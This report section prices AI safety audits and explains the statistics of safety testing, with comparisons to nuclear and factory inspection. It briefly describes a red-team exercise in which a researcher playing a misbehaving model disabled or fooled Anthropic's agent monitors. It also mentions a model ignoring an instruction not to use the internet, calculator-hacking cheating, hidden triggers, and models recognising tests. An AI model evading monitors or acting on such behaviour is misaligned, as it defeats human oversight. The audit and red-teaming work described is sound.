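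Some engagements that don't depend on a release date have lasted longer. METR's *Updates* page lists two exercises in 2026 in which its staff attacked the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. At $200 an hour, the staff time would have cost about $24,000 for the Anthropic exercise and $48,000 for the OpenAI one, a small fraction of the price of a level 1 audit.

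The Anthropic exercise shows how much one person can learn in that time. The METR researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought that current models, whose reasoning the monitors can read, would find it very hard to do the same.

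Investigating the causes of an incident takes even longer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

### Working inside the developer

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. The arrangements that followed differ a good deal in how much evaluators can see and what they can publish.

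Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive material. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

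These terms are clearly better than METR's earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But because of the veto, readers of a favourable review could not have been sure that an unfavourable one would have been published.

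OpenAI announced its own programme with four outside groups on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's part is the largest for which both the staffing and the length are public. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the people and systems meant to control them. They plan to examine whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. At $200 an hour, the team's time would cost about $770,000.

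Apollo will publish two reports. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what it hears from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

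*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter engagement by Transluce, a non-profit research group. Its staff work on site for six weeks from early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. They can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' full chains of thought. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends.

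The pilot agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders can't test themselves. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

The last two in the group are METR and Goodfire, an interpretability company. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed during the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. It will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz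 thinks the work looks much like a contractor's. If so, it may make the models safer without the public learning much about them.

OpenAI's programme offers less than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot's restrictions with that pledge, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to employee level. Whether or not deeper access leads to better findings, evaluators who have it need to budget for enough staff and computing to use it. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or companies give their findings little weight.

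### What evaluators have to spend

Evaluators disclose more about their grants than about their spending. METR received its first large grant in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative that brings donors together. METR's share was about $17 million of the $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, according to *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in total.

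In August 2026 METR reported that donors had since committed much more, about $71 million in six months. That would pay for about seven of the $10 million assessments METR has described, if it did nothing else. One such assessment would cost two-thirds of the $15 million that METR had wanted for all three lines of work in 2026.

For scale, Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and tests models, received a $22.7 million grant in October 2026, according to its *Support us* page. An earlier grant gave it $600,000 for computing. METR's three researchers used credits worth two-thirds as much during their six days at OpenAI.

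Staff numbers limit evaluators too. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website, not counting its leadership, so a team of six at Anthropic equals about a quarter of that number. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a METR statement that describes METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. They were struggling to build benchmarks quickly enough and to do all the assessments companies and governments wanted. At $200 an hour, keeping six people at one developer for a year costs about $2.3 million. Doing the same at four developers would cost over $9 million and take 24 people, almost as many as METR's technical staff.

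METR's description of its funding doesn't include an annual budget or salaries, so readers can't use it to check the $200 hourly rate. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free tokens from them. A small part of its income comes from a contract to provide technical assistance to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees rules for advanced AI models. METR doesn't state the contract's value.

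### Terms that remain private

Evaluators disclose more about their working conditions than they used to. Transluce will document its conditions using a published standard, and Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what limited its work. But these disclosures are mostly summaries of agreements, and the public can't compare them with the contracts.

Prices are the largest gap in the public information. OpenAI does not appear to have published what, if anything, it pays Apollo and Goodfire, or the value of the computing it supplies to any of the four groups. An audit can be expensive even when the auditor charges nothing. METR charged OpenAI no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but the work used about $400,000 in credits, and METR's donors paid for the staff time.

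The scope of an engagement can be just as hard to establish. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, OpenAI had interpreted Apollo's assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo's announcement had described work across training, testing and internal use, which supports its complaint, but only the agreement would show how much of that access OpenAI had committed to provide.

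## What a given number of tests can show

A clean test rules out harm rates above some level, which depends on the number of trials, but it never proves that a model's harm rate is zero. Before paying for a test, an auditor can therefore work out which rates a clean result would rule out.

### When no trial shows harm

Suppose a model does something harmful in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent of each other. The chance that one trial is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance at 5%:

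(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of runs of n tests would have no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Doctors use it too, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), because an event that has not happened in a small group of patients may still be a real risk.

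The upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n if one of the n tests fails, and to about 6.3/n if two fail. When the UK AI Security Institute explicitly told GPT-6 Astra not to use the internet, the model targeted outside projects in 2 of 500 runs. The observed rate was 0.4%, but the true rate in that set-up could plausibly be as high as 1.3%.

The short-answer benchmark priced earlier costs about 5 cents a trial, and a long agent run costs a little over $100. At those prices, the bound costs:

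| Harm rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | At 5 cents a trial | At $100 a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $15 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $150 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $1,500 | $3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $15,000 | $30 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $150,000 | $300 million |

A rate of one in a million can matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, something that happens once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. Ruling out such a rate is affordable for short answers, but for long agent tasks it would cost far more than the roughly $10 million METR estimated for a rigorous two-month assessment.

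### How far a clean result should change a belief

The zero-failure bound depends only on how often an unsafe model would pass. But a safe model, meaning one with an acceptable harm rate, can also fail some tests, and an auditor usually wants to know whether the result came from a safe model or an unsafe one. The auditor can compare the two using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the updated odds. If the prior odds are even and the ratio is 0.1, the updated odds are 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%.

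Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to clean results. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research arm. The calculation compares an unsafe model with harm rate p to an acceptable model whose rate is a fraction r of that. The likelihood ratio for n clean trials is [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ. For small p, bringing this down to a chosen value τ (tau) requires:

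n ≥ −ln(τ) / (p(1 − r))

Here n is the number of independent trials, all of them clean, and ln is the natural logarithm. τ is the factor by which the auditor wants to multiply the odds, so 0.5 halves them and 0.1 cuts them to a tenth. If the acceptable model never does harm, r is zero, and τ = 0.05 gives n = 3/p, the same as the rule of three.

Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, which means distinguishing an unsafe model from one that does harm half as often. If the unsafe model's harm rate is 1%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that the model being tested is unsafe, and 458 cut them to a tenth. At a harm rate of 0.1%, even 520 clean prompts only multiply the odds by 0.77, so an auditor who started with a 50% chance that the model was unsafe would still put it at about 44%. Halving the odds at this rate takes 1,386 clean prompts, and cutting them to a tenth takes 4,602.

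The right value of τ depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. A clean result justifies release only if it cuts those odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. Running 92,097 prompts would cost about $4,600 with short answers and $9.2 million with long agent runs.

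Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds on a fixed budget. With at most 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds when the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For harms rarer than that, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

The formula is sound, but the limit of 100,000 trials is Kaur's assumption. That number of short answers would cost only $5,000, and many developers could afford 30 times more. The same number of long agent runs would cost $10 million. The limit therefore depends mainly on price, and it is a much more serious obstacle for agents than for chatbots.

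Whether one harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean result depends on the unsafe model's harm rate. If that rate is 0.01%, a clean result on 520 prompts barely changes the odds that the model is unsafe, while one harmful answer almost doubles them. The harmful answer is the stronger evidence at rates below about 0.13%. Kaur also says, correctly, that at 1% a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. This is easy to misread because both results are then evidence that the model is acceptable. The unsafe model would average about five harmful answers in 520 and the acceptable one between two and three, so a single harmful answer fits the acceptable model better.

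These results also depend on comparing two models with fairly similar harm rates. If the acceptable model had a thousandth of the unsafe model's harm rate, one failure could multiply the odds that the audited model is unsafe by nearly 1,000. For rare harms, the most useful tests are therefore those with a real chance of finding a failure.

### Eight evaluation suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used evaluation suites, which ranged from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Kaur took the harm rates from published estimates, so the suites differ only in size.

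A model that does harm on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 prompts without a failure. Seven of the eight suites are at least that large, but none is large enough to rule out a harm rate of 0.1% with the same confidence. A model with that lower rate would pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench 59% of the time and all 313 in StrongREJECT 73% of the time.

Comparing two models is harder than checking one. If a new version halved the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, AdvBench would detect the improvement only 23% of the time, and the largest suite 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

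Kaur's comparison puts different kinds of tests on one scale, including a suite that measures whether models refuse harmless requests and a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. But the basic shortfall is clear, and computing costs don't explain it, since running 3,700 short prompts on each of two models would cost about $370. Writing thousands of substantially different prompts is much harder.

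### Sharper tests and larger ones

A test can provide more evidence without more trials if it better separates safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Such a campaign fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, so a failed campaign divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at a harm rate of 0.1%.

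Whether the campaign is the better purchase depends on prices. Trajectory Labs' attack on Claude Fable 5.1 cost an estimated $15,000. If a campaign at that price were as good as Kaur's example, each halving of the odds would cost about $4,700. With a benchmark, each halving costs a little under half the amount in the table above, which at a harm rate of 0.1% is about $70 with short answers and $139,000 with long agent runs.

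The campaign costs less than testing with short answers only if the harm rate is below about 1 in 68,000, but it costs less than testing with long agent runs at any rate below about 3%. So auditors should usually spend on more trials when trials are cheap and the harm is fairly common, and on better attacks otherwise. The comparison is rough because a benchmark measures how often harm occurs, while a campaign tests whether an attacker can cause it.

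Kaur's rates of 90% and 10% are only illustrative. To measure the 90% rate, an auditor has to run the campaign against models known to be unsafe. Developers often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks on them succeed. The 10% rate is harder to measure because it requires models known to be safe. A model that recognises the test may also behave better than the known unsafe models did, which would make surviving the campaign weaker evidence of safety.

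A campaign in which an attacker adapts each prompt to the last answer also counts as one trial, even if it contains 100 prompts. A second trial means starting again with a different attacker who knows nothing of the first attempt.

The attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, is a poor guide to how much a test can show. Suppose a second campaign also succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but against 85% of safe ones as well. If a model survives this campaign, the odds that it is unsafe fall by only a third. Surviving it five times is still weaker evidence of safety than surviving the first campaign once.

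Success rates from different tests may not be comparable, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Some tests count an attack as successful if any of many attempts works, while others allow only one attempt. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of working at least once in 50 independent attempts, so a developer could report either 1% or 40% for the same model.

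Access to a model's internals can reduce the number of trials needed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models' activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by how probable it was in the original model. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

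Liu and colleagues instead leave the model unchanged. They pause its answers partway, make extra copies of those that seem to be heading towards harm, and drop some of the others. Statistical weights again correct for this, and the method also works best with access to the model's internals.

These methods need far fewer trials than the formula implies, which qualifies Kaur's conclusion about rare harms. But they estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt, so they can't find prompts that nobody thought to include. Angell and colleagues tested them on small open models giving single answers, so the methods may not save as many trials on long agent tasks.

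### Similar prompts

All of these calculations assume independent trials. Real benchmarks often contain groups of similar prompts, such as one request reworded 25 times. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so those 25 prompts provide less information than 25 unrelated ones would.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this effect on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. Correcting for related questions made the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, 3.05 times as large on a reading test with groups of questions about the same passage, 1.88 times as large on a maths test that repeats the same problems in several languages, and 1.10 times as large on another reading test. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the tests would need about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2 times as many questions,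 respectively, to be as precise as they seemed before the correction. All three tests measure ability, so the effect on safety tests could be different.

An auditor can estimate the effect in advance with a standard formula:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each group, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 25 prompts per group and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the test needs 3.4 times as many prompts as it would if the results were unrelated. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the groups directly when they matter.

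The long agent test priced earlier had ten tasks, each run ten times on every checkpoint. If all 100 runs on the final checkpoint were clean and independent, the upper limit on the harm rate would be just under 3%. If repeats of the same task were correlated with a ρ of 0.1, the 100 runs would count as about 53 independent ones, and the limit would rise to nearly 6%. If every repeat of a task gave the same result, they would count as only ten, and the limit would be about 26%.

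Adding new prompts is therefore usually better than repeating old ones. In one of Miller's examples, even unlimited repeats could remove only two-thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error). The remaining third came from the choice of prompts.

Repeating a request can reveal harmful answers that asking once would miss. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

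Developers should also say what they are counting. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts to its older Claude 2 model produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The company sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers can't tell how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Kaur points out that users receive individual answers, so the missing number is the more useful one.

### Test prompts and real use

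A larger sample makes up for similar prompts, but not for the wrong kind of prompt. If a model behaves badly only on requests that the test leaves out, adding more prompts of the same kind won't reveal it. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is to be expected because the benchmark prompts were designed to imitate attackers, and there was no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

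OpenAI has tested how well real conversations can predict a new model's harm rates after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and compared the harm rates in those replies with the rates after release. Where a rate changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them.

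The predicted rates were less accurate. Most were within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but the worst was 21 times too low. The replays predicted that GPT-5.4 would show a kind of cheating called calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. Overall, the replays did no better than assuming that the new model would behave like the last one, because many of the rates hardly changed.

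Allowing for these errors requires larger samples. If a replay could understate the real rate by a factor of five, an auditor has to show that the rate in replays is below 0.02% to show that the real rate is below 0.1%. That takes 15,000 clean trials instead of 3,000. Allowing for an error as large as the worst one would take 63,000.

Outside auditors can do something similar without a developer's private data. OpenAI also replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that users had agreed to share. If the conversations were independent and none showed a given harm, the upper limit on that harm's rate in similar conversations would be 0.003%. The test would cost about $5,000. But Williams and colleagues found that the public conversations gave weaker predictions than OpenAI's own.

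### Graders that make mistakes

Graders can miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones. Misses make a clean result less informative. If a grader catches a share s of harmful answers, the zero-failure bound becomes 3/(n × s), so reaching the same bound takes 1/s times as many trials.

This effect varies a lot. The grader in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) missed 16.4% of harmful answers, so a test using it would need about 20% more trials. A grader in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) missed 76 of 146 harmful answers, so a test using that one would need more than twice as many trials.

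This adjustment works only if the auditor knows how much the grader misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that flagged no defects in one batch of an AI agent's work. The usual statistical correction adjusts the number of flags, so it could not recover the true defect rate from zero flags.

False alarms distort the measured harm rate more when harm is rare, because there are more harmless answers to flag by mistake. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that this tends to push the measured rate up. The grader in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* flagged 303 of 5,000 answers as harmful, but only 70 of those were. It measured a harm rate of 6.1%, when the true rate was 2.9%.

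The simplest remedy is for people to reread the flagged answers. At a minute each, 303 answers would take about five hours and cost $1,000. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the harms the grader missed.

The alternative is a statistical correction, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For harm rates, it is:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

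Here f is the share of harmless answers that the grader wrongly flags. For the grader above, f is 4.8% and s is 47.9%, and the formula turns 6.1% back into 2.9%. But the corrected estimate needs about 11 times as many trials to be as precise as one from a perfect grader.

The auditor also needs human labels to measure f and s, and many more of them when the harm is rare. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 human-labelled harmless answers with no false alarms to show that a grader wrongly flags less than 0.1% of harmless answers. At a minute each, labelling them takes 50 hours and costs $10,000, so the labels can easily cost more than the trials.

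Error rates measured on one set of answers may not apply to another. The MLCommons grader wrongly flagged 37.9% of the answers that people had labelled safe, but it flagged only 18.65% of all answers to the benchmark's attacks. Applying the correction would give a negative harm rate, so the grader's error rates must have differed between the two sets. Maple and colleagues warn against treating their harm rates as precise.

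Attacks are especially likely to cause this problem because they often produce text unlike the examples used to check the grader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that AI graders were on average only slightly better than chance at judging such text. Some attacks may therefore seem successful only because they confuse the grader.

All these problems can occur in one audit. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a model's harm rate in real use is below 0.1%, which would take 3,000 clean trials under ideal conditions. If the prompts come in groups of 25 similar ones, the grader misses half of the harms, and the test may understate the real rate by a factor of five, the auditor would need about 34 times as many trials, or 102,000. That would cost about $5,100 if each trial is a short answer, or $10.2 million if each is a long agent run.

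## How inspectors in other fields choose what to check

Like AI auditors, inspectors of nuclear stores, factory goods and polluting plants can check only a small part of what might be wrong. They have had decades to work out what to check and how much. Their methods depend on a few conditions, only some of which hold for AI models.

### Sampling nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries are not secretly taking nuclear material from civilian plants to make weapons. A plant's operator declares how much material each container holds, and inspectors measure a random sample of containers to see whether the declarations are true. The agency's formula for the size of the sample is:

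n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of containers, β (beta) is how large a chance of missing a theft the inspectors will accept, and d is the number of containers the operator would have to falsify to obtain a given amount of material.

If inspectors measure n of the N containers, each falsified one has a chance of about 1 − n/N of being left out of the sample. The chance that all d of them are left out is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

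Suppose a store has 1,000 containers, each with 0.8 kg of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so an operator who empties containers completely would have to empty ten to get that much. For a 95% chance of detection, β (the chance of missing the theft) is 0.05, and β^(1/10) is about 0.741. The inspectors therefore need 1,000 × (1 − 0.741), or 259 checks. The formula is an approximation, but Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, showed that an exact calculation lowers the answer by at most three checks. In this example, the exact answer is 258.

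The IAEA often accepts a much lower chance of detection. Its usual levels are 20%, 50% and 90%, which would take 23, 67 and 206 checks in this store. Raising the chance from 90% to 95% would take another 53 checks, more than twice the number needed to reach 20%.

The formula also assumes that every container holds the same amount. This is rarely quite true, as Jaech and Donoho (1989) point out in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*. If five of the containers held 1.6 kg each, the operator could empty only those five, and the inspectors would need 451 checks.

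### Many crude measurements and a few precise ones

An operator who wants to steal 8 kg can take a tenth of the material from each of 100 containers, or a hundredth from each of all 1,000, without emptying any of them. Spreading the theft makes inspectors more likely to pick an affected container but less likely to notice that anything is missing from it.

If 100 containers are affected, about 30 checks give a 95% chance of picking at least one of them, but the instrument has to be able to detect that a tenth of a container's contents is missing. If all 1,000 are affected, one check is enough, provided the instrument can detect a missing hundredth. The inspectors could therefore make 259 checks, using a simple radiation detector on 229 containers, a better instrument on 29 and an expensive laboratory analysis on only one.

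An instrument will generally miss a shortfall smaller than its typical error, so inspectors need a more sensitive instrument for smaller shortfalls, but they can use it on fewer items. The IAEA calls this a nested plan. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann set out the mathematics in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*.

### Stopping the operator from preparing

A random sample is good evidence about the containers outside it only if the operator can't prepare for the inspection. Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues (1994), in *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification*, give three conditions. Every item must be available for selection. The operator must declare what the items contain before knowing which ones inspectors will check, and must not alter an item after learning it was chosen.

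They tried this in 1993 at a Westinghouse plant in South Carolina that makes fuel for nuclear reactors. Staff regularly entered details of new fuel assemblies in a sealed computer, called a "mailbox", and could not edit the entries later. Inspectors arrived unannounced eight times in six months and compared the entries with what they found. The test showed that the method was practical, but the plant could not always keep assemblies on site for as long as planned. About 20% of those it packed had been available for four days or fewer, so inspectors could have missed some between visits.

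### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

The formula itself is of little use for choosing test prompts, because there is no fixed number of prompts to sample from. If 1% of the containers are false and the store keeps growing, the number of checks needed rises from 259 to 299, which is the zero-failure bound for a harm rate of 1%.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows what d should be for an AI model. In a nuclear store, d has a minimum because a bomb needs several kilograms of material. But a single answer from an AI model that helps someone make a weapon could cause a disaster. With d = 1, even a store of 1,000 containers would need 950 checks.

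A fault may also appear only under a rare trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it reads one sequence of three words, from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion such sequences, so testing 100,000 of them at random would have a one in ten million chance of including the trigger. An auditor would need some other way to find it, such as examining the training data or the model's internals.

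But auditors also examine things they can count, such as training environments, incident reports and transcripts. If ten of a developer's 1,000 training environments rewarded cheating, an auditor who examined 259 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The formula works as well here as it does for plutonium if the developer hands over the full list and the auditor can recognise a bad environment.

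An AI auditor can also use a nested plan, running a cheap automatic grader on every transcript, having people read some of them, and saving interpretability analysis for a few. The analogy is imperfect because inspectors know how small a shortfall their instruments can detect, while a grader may miss a whole type of harm. The transcripts people read should therefore include some that the grader passed.

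The three conditions for a random sample are also worth copying in AI audits. A developer could list its models and state its safety claims before the auditor reveals any tests. It could also give the auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, so the auditor could later check whether the released model was the one it tested. Auditors do not always have a fixed model to test, as Apollo Research found with Claude Opus 4.6.

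### Acceptance sampling in factories

A manufacturer that buys parts in batches can use acceptance sampling to decide whether each batch is good enough without testing every part. It tests n parts chosen at random and accepts the batch if no more than c are defective.

The buyer can mistakenly reject a good batch or accept a bad one. The chance of the first mistake is called the producer's risk, and the chance of the second is the consumer's risk. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% and 10% as their respective standard values. In one of its examples, the buyer tests 134 parts from a batch of 1,000 and accepts the batch if it finds no more than three defects. A batch with 1% defective parts has a 97% chance of passing, and one with 5% has an 8% chance.

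Testing in two stages saves work. The buyer first tests 88 parts, accepts the batch if at most one is defective, and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, the buyer tests another 88 and accepts the batch if the total is no more than four. This gives almost the same protection as testing in one stage, but a batch with 1% defective parts needs only about 106 tests on average.

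Buyers can also use a supplier's record to decide how much to test. During the Second World War, the US military developed schemes for this because it could not inspect every munition. Their main international descendant is a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* summarises how inspection changes:

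| Current inspection | What happens | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The buyer rejects two of five or fewer consecutive batches | Tightened |
| Normal | A long run of good batches | Reduced |
| Tightened | The buyer accepts five batches in a row | Normal |
| Tightened | The buyer rejects five batches | Stop sampling inspection |
| Reduced | The buyer rejects one batch | Normal |

The run of good batches must be at least 10 or 15 long, depending on the plan, so a supplier can lose the buyer's trust much faster than it can earn it. The 2026 edition also lets buyers skip some batches from suppliers with consistently good results.

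For batches of 151 to 280 parts and a target of 1% defective, normal inspection tests 50 parts and tightened inspection tests 80. Both pass the batch if the sample has no more than one defective part. A batch with 5% defective parts has a 28% chance of passing normal inspection and a 9% chance of passing tightened inspection. Tightening also raises, from 9% to 19%, the chance of rejecting a batch that meets the 1% target. The pressure this puts on suppliers is deliberate. According to the previous edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), the scheme works through the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejected batches.

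### Why a good record counts for less in AI

ISO intends its rules for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one production process. Successive AI models don't fit this description well, because each may have different training data, methods and abilities, which makes it more like the first batch from a new factory. The series is also short. A developer that released four major models a year would need almost four years to produce 15 good ones in a row, and by then the first results would be weak evidence about the latest model.

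The first bad batch is also a much bigger problem in AI. Switching protects a factory over the long run, but the first bad batch gets only normal inspection and may well pass. The damage in a factory is limited to a few hundred parts. An AI developer supplies all its users with the same model, so a fault the audit misses reaches them all at once. A developer's good record is therefore a poor reason to test its next, more capable model less.

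Switching rules make more sense for repeated checks on a model that stays the same, such as weekly samples of its conversations with users. A developer could take larger samples as soon as problems appear and return to smaller ones only after several weeks without problems.

Two-stage testing also suits short, automated tests, because a clearly good or bad model would usually need only the first stage. It's less practical for long agent tasks such as the Zero Energy cyber range, where a tester with only a few days may not have time for a second stage.

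### Inspection games

Acceptance sampling treats defects as accidents. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish this from an inspection game, in which the inspected party may break the rules on purpose and chooses its actions with the inspector in mind. The study of these games grew out of arms control work in the 1960s, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

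In the simplest version, a violator gains g if the inspector misses the violation and loses f if the inspector finds it. If the chance of detection is p, the violator can expect to gain:

(1 − p) × g − p × f

Cheating stops being worthwhile when this is zero or less, which happens when:

p ≥ g / (g + f)

If g is 1 and f is 9, a 10% chance of detection is enough. In the store with 1,000 containers, this would take only 11 checks, compared with 259 for a 95% chance. This is a good argument for the IAEA's lower detection levels, as long as the penalties are severe. If f were only 0.1, the chance of detection would have to be 91%, which would take 214 checks.

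False alarms weaken deterrence because people who obey the rules can still be punished. The model in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) includes this effect. If an honest operator has a 10% chance of a false alarm and would lose 5 from one, its expected loss is 0.5. To make cheating unattractive, the chance of detecting a real violation then has to be 15%, up from 10% without false alarms.

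### The value of unpredictability

Suppose an inspector visits a plant in four different weeks of the year, and a violation takes one week and leaves no traces. If the operator knows the dates, the chance of detection is zero. If the inspector picks the weeks at random and keeps them secret, the chance is 4 in 52, or about 8%. If the evidence lasts for four weeks, the chance rises to 28%. Making the visits unpredictable adds very little cost because the number of visits stays the same.

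The inspector should keep the dates secret but make it known that random visits will happen. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses an inspector who commits to a random schedule with a limited number of inspections. The inspected party then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain, but is no longer deterred once it can see that the inspector has used them all.

Random inspections also lose much of their value if violators can recognise the inspectors. Avenhaus discusses ticket checks on public transport in Munich, where the treasurer complained in 1997 that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In theory, the city was checking about the right share of passengers. One explanation Avenhaus gives is that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets.

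### Deterring developers, and models

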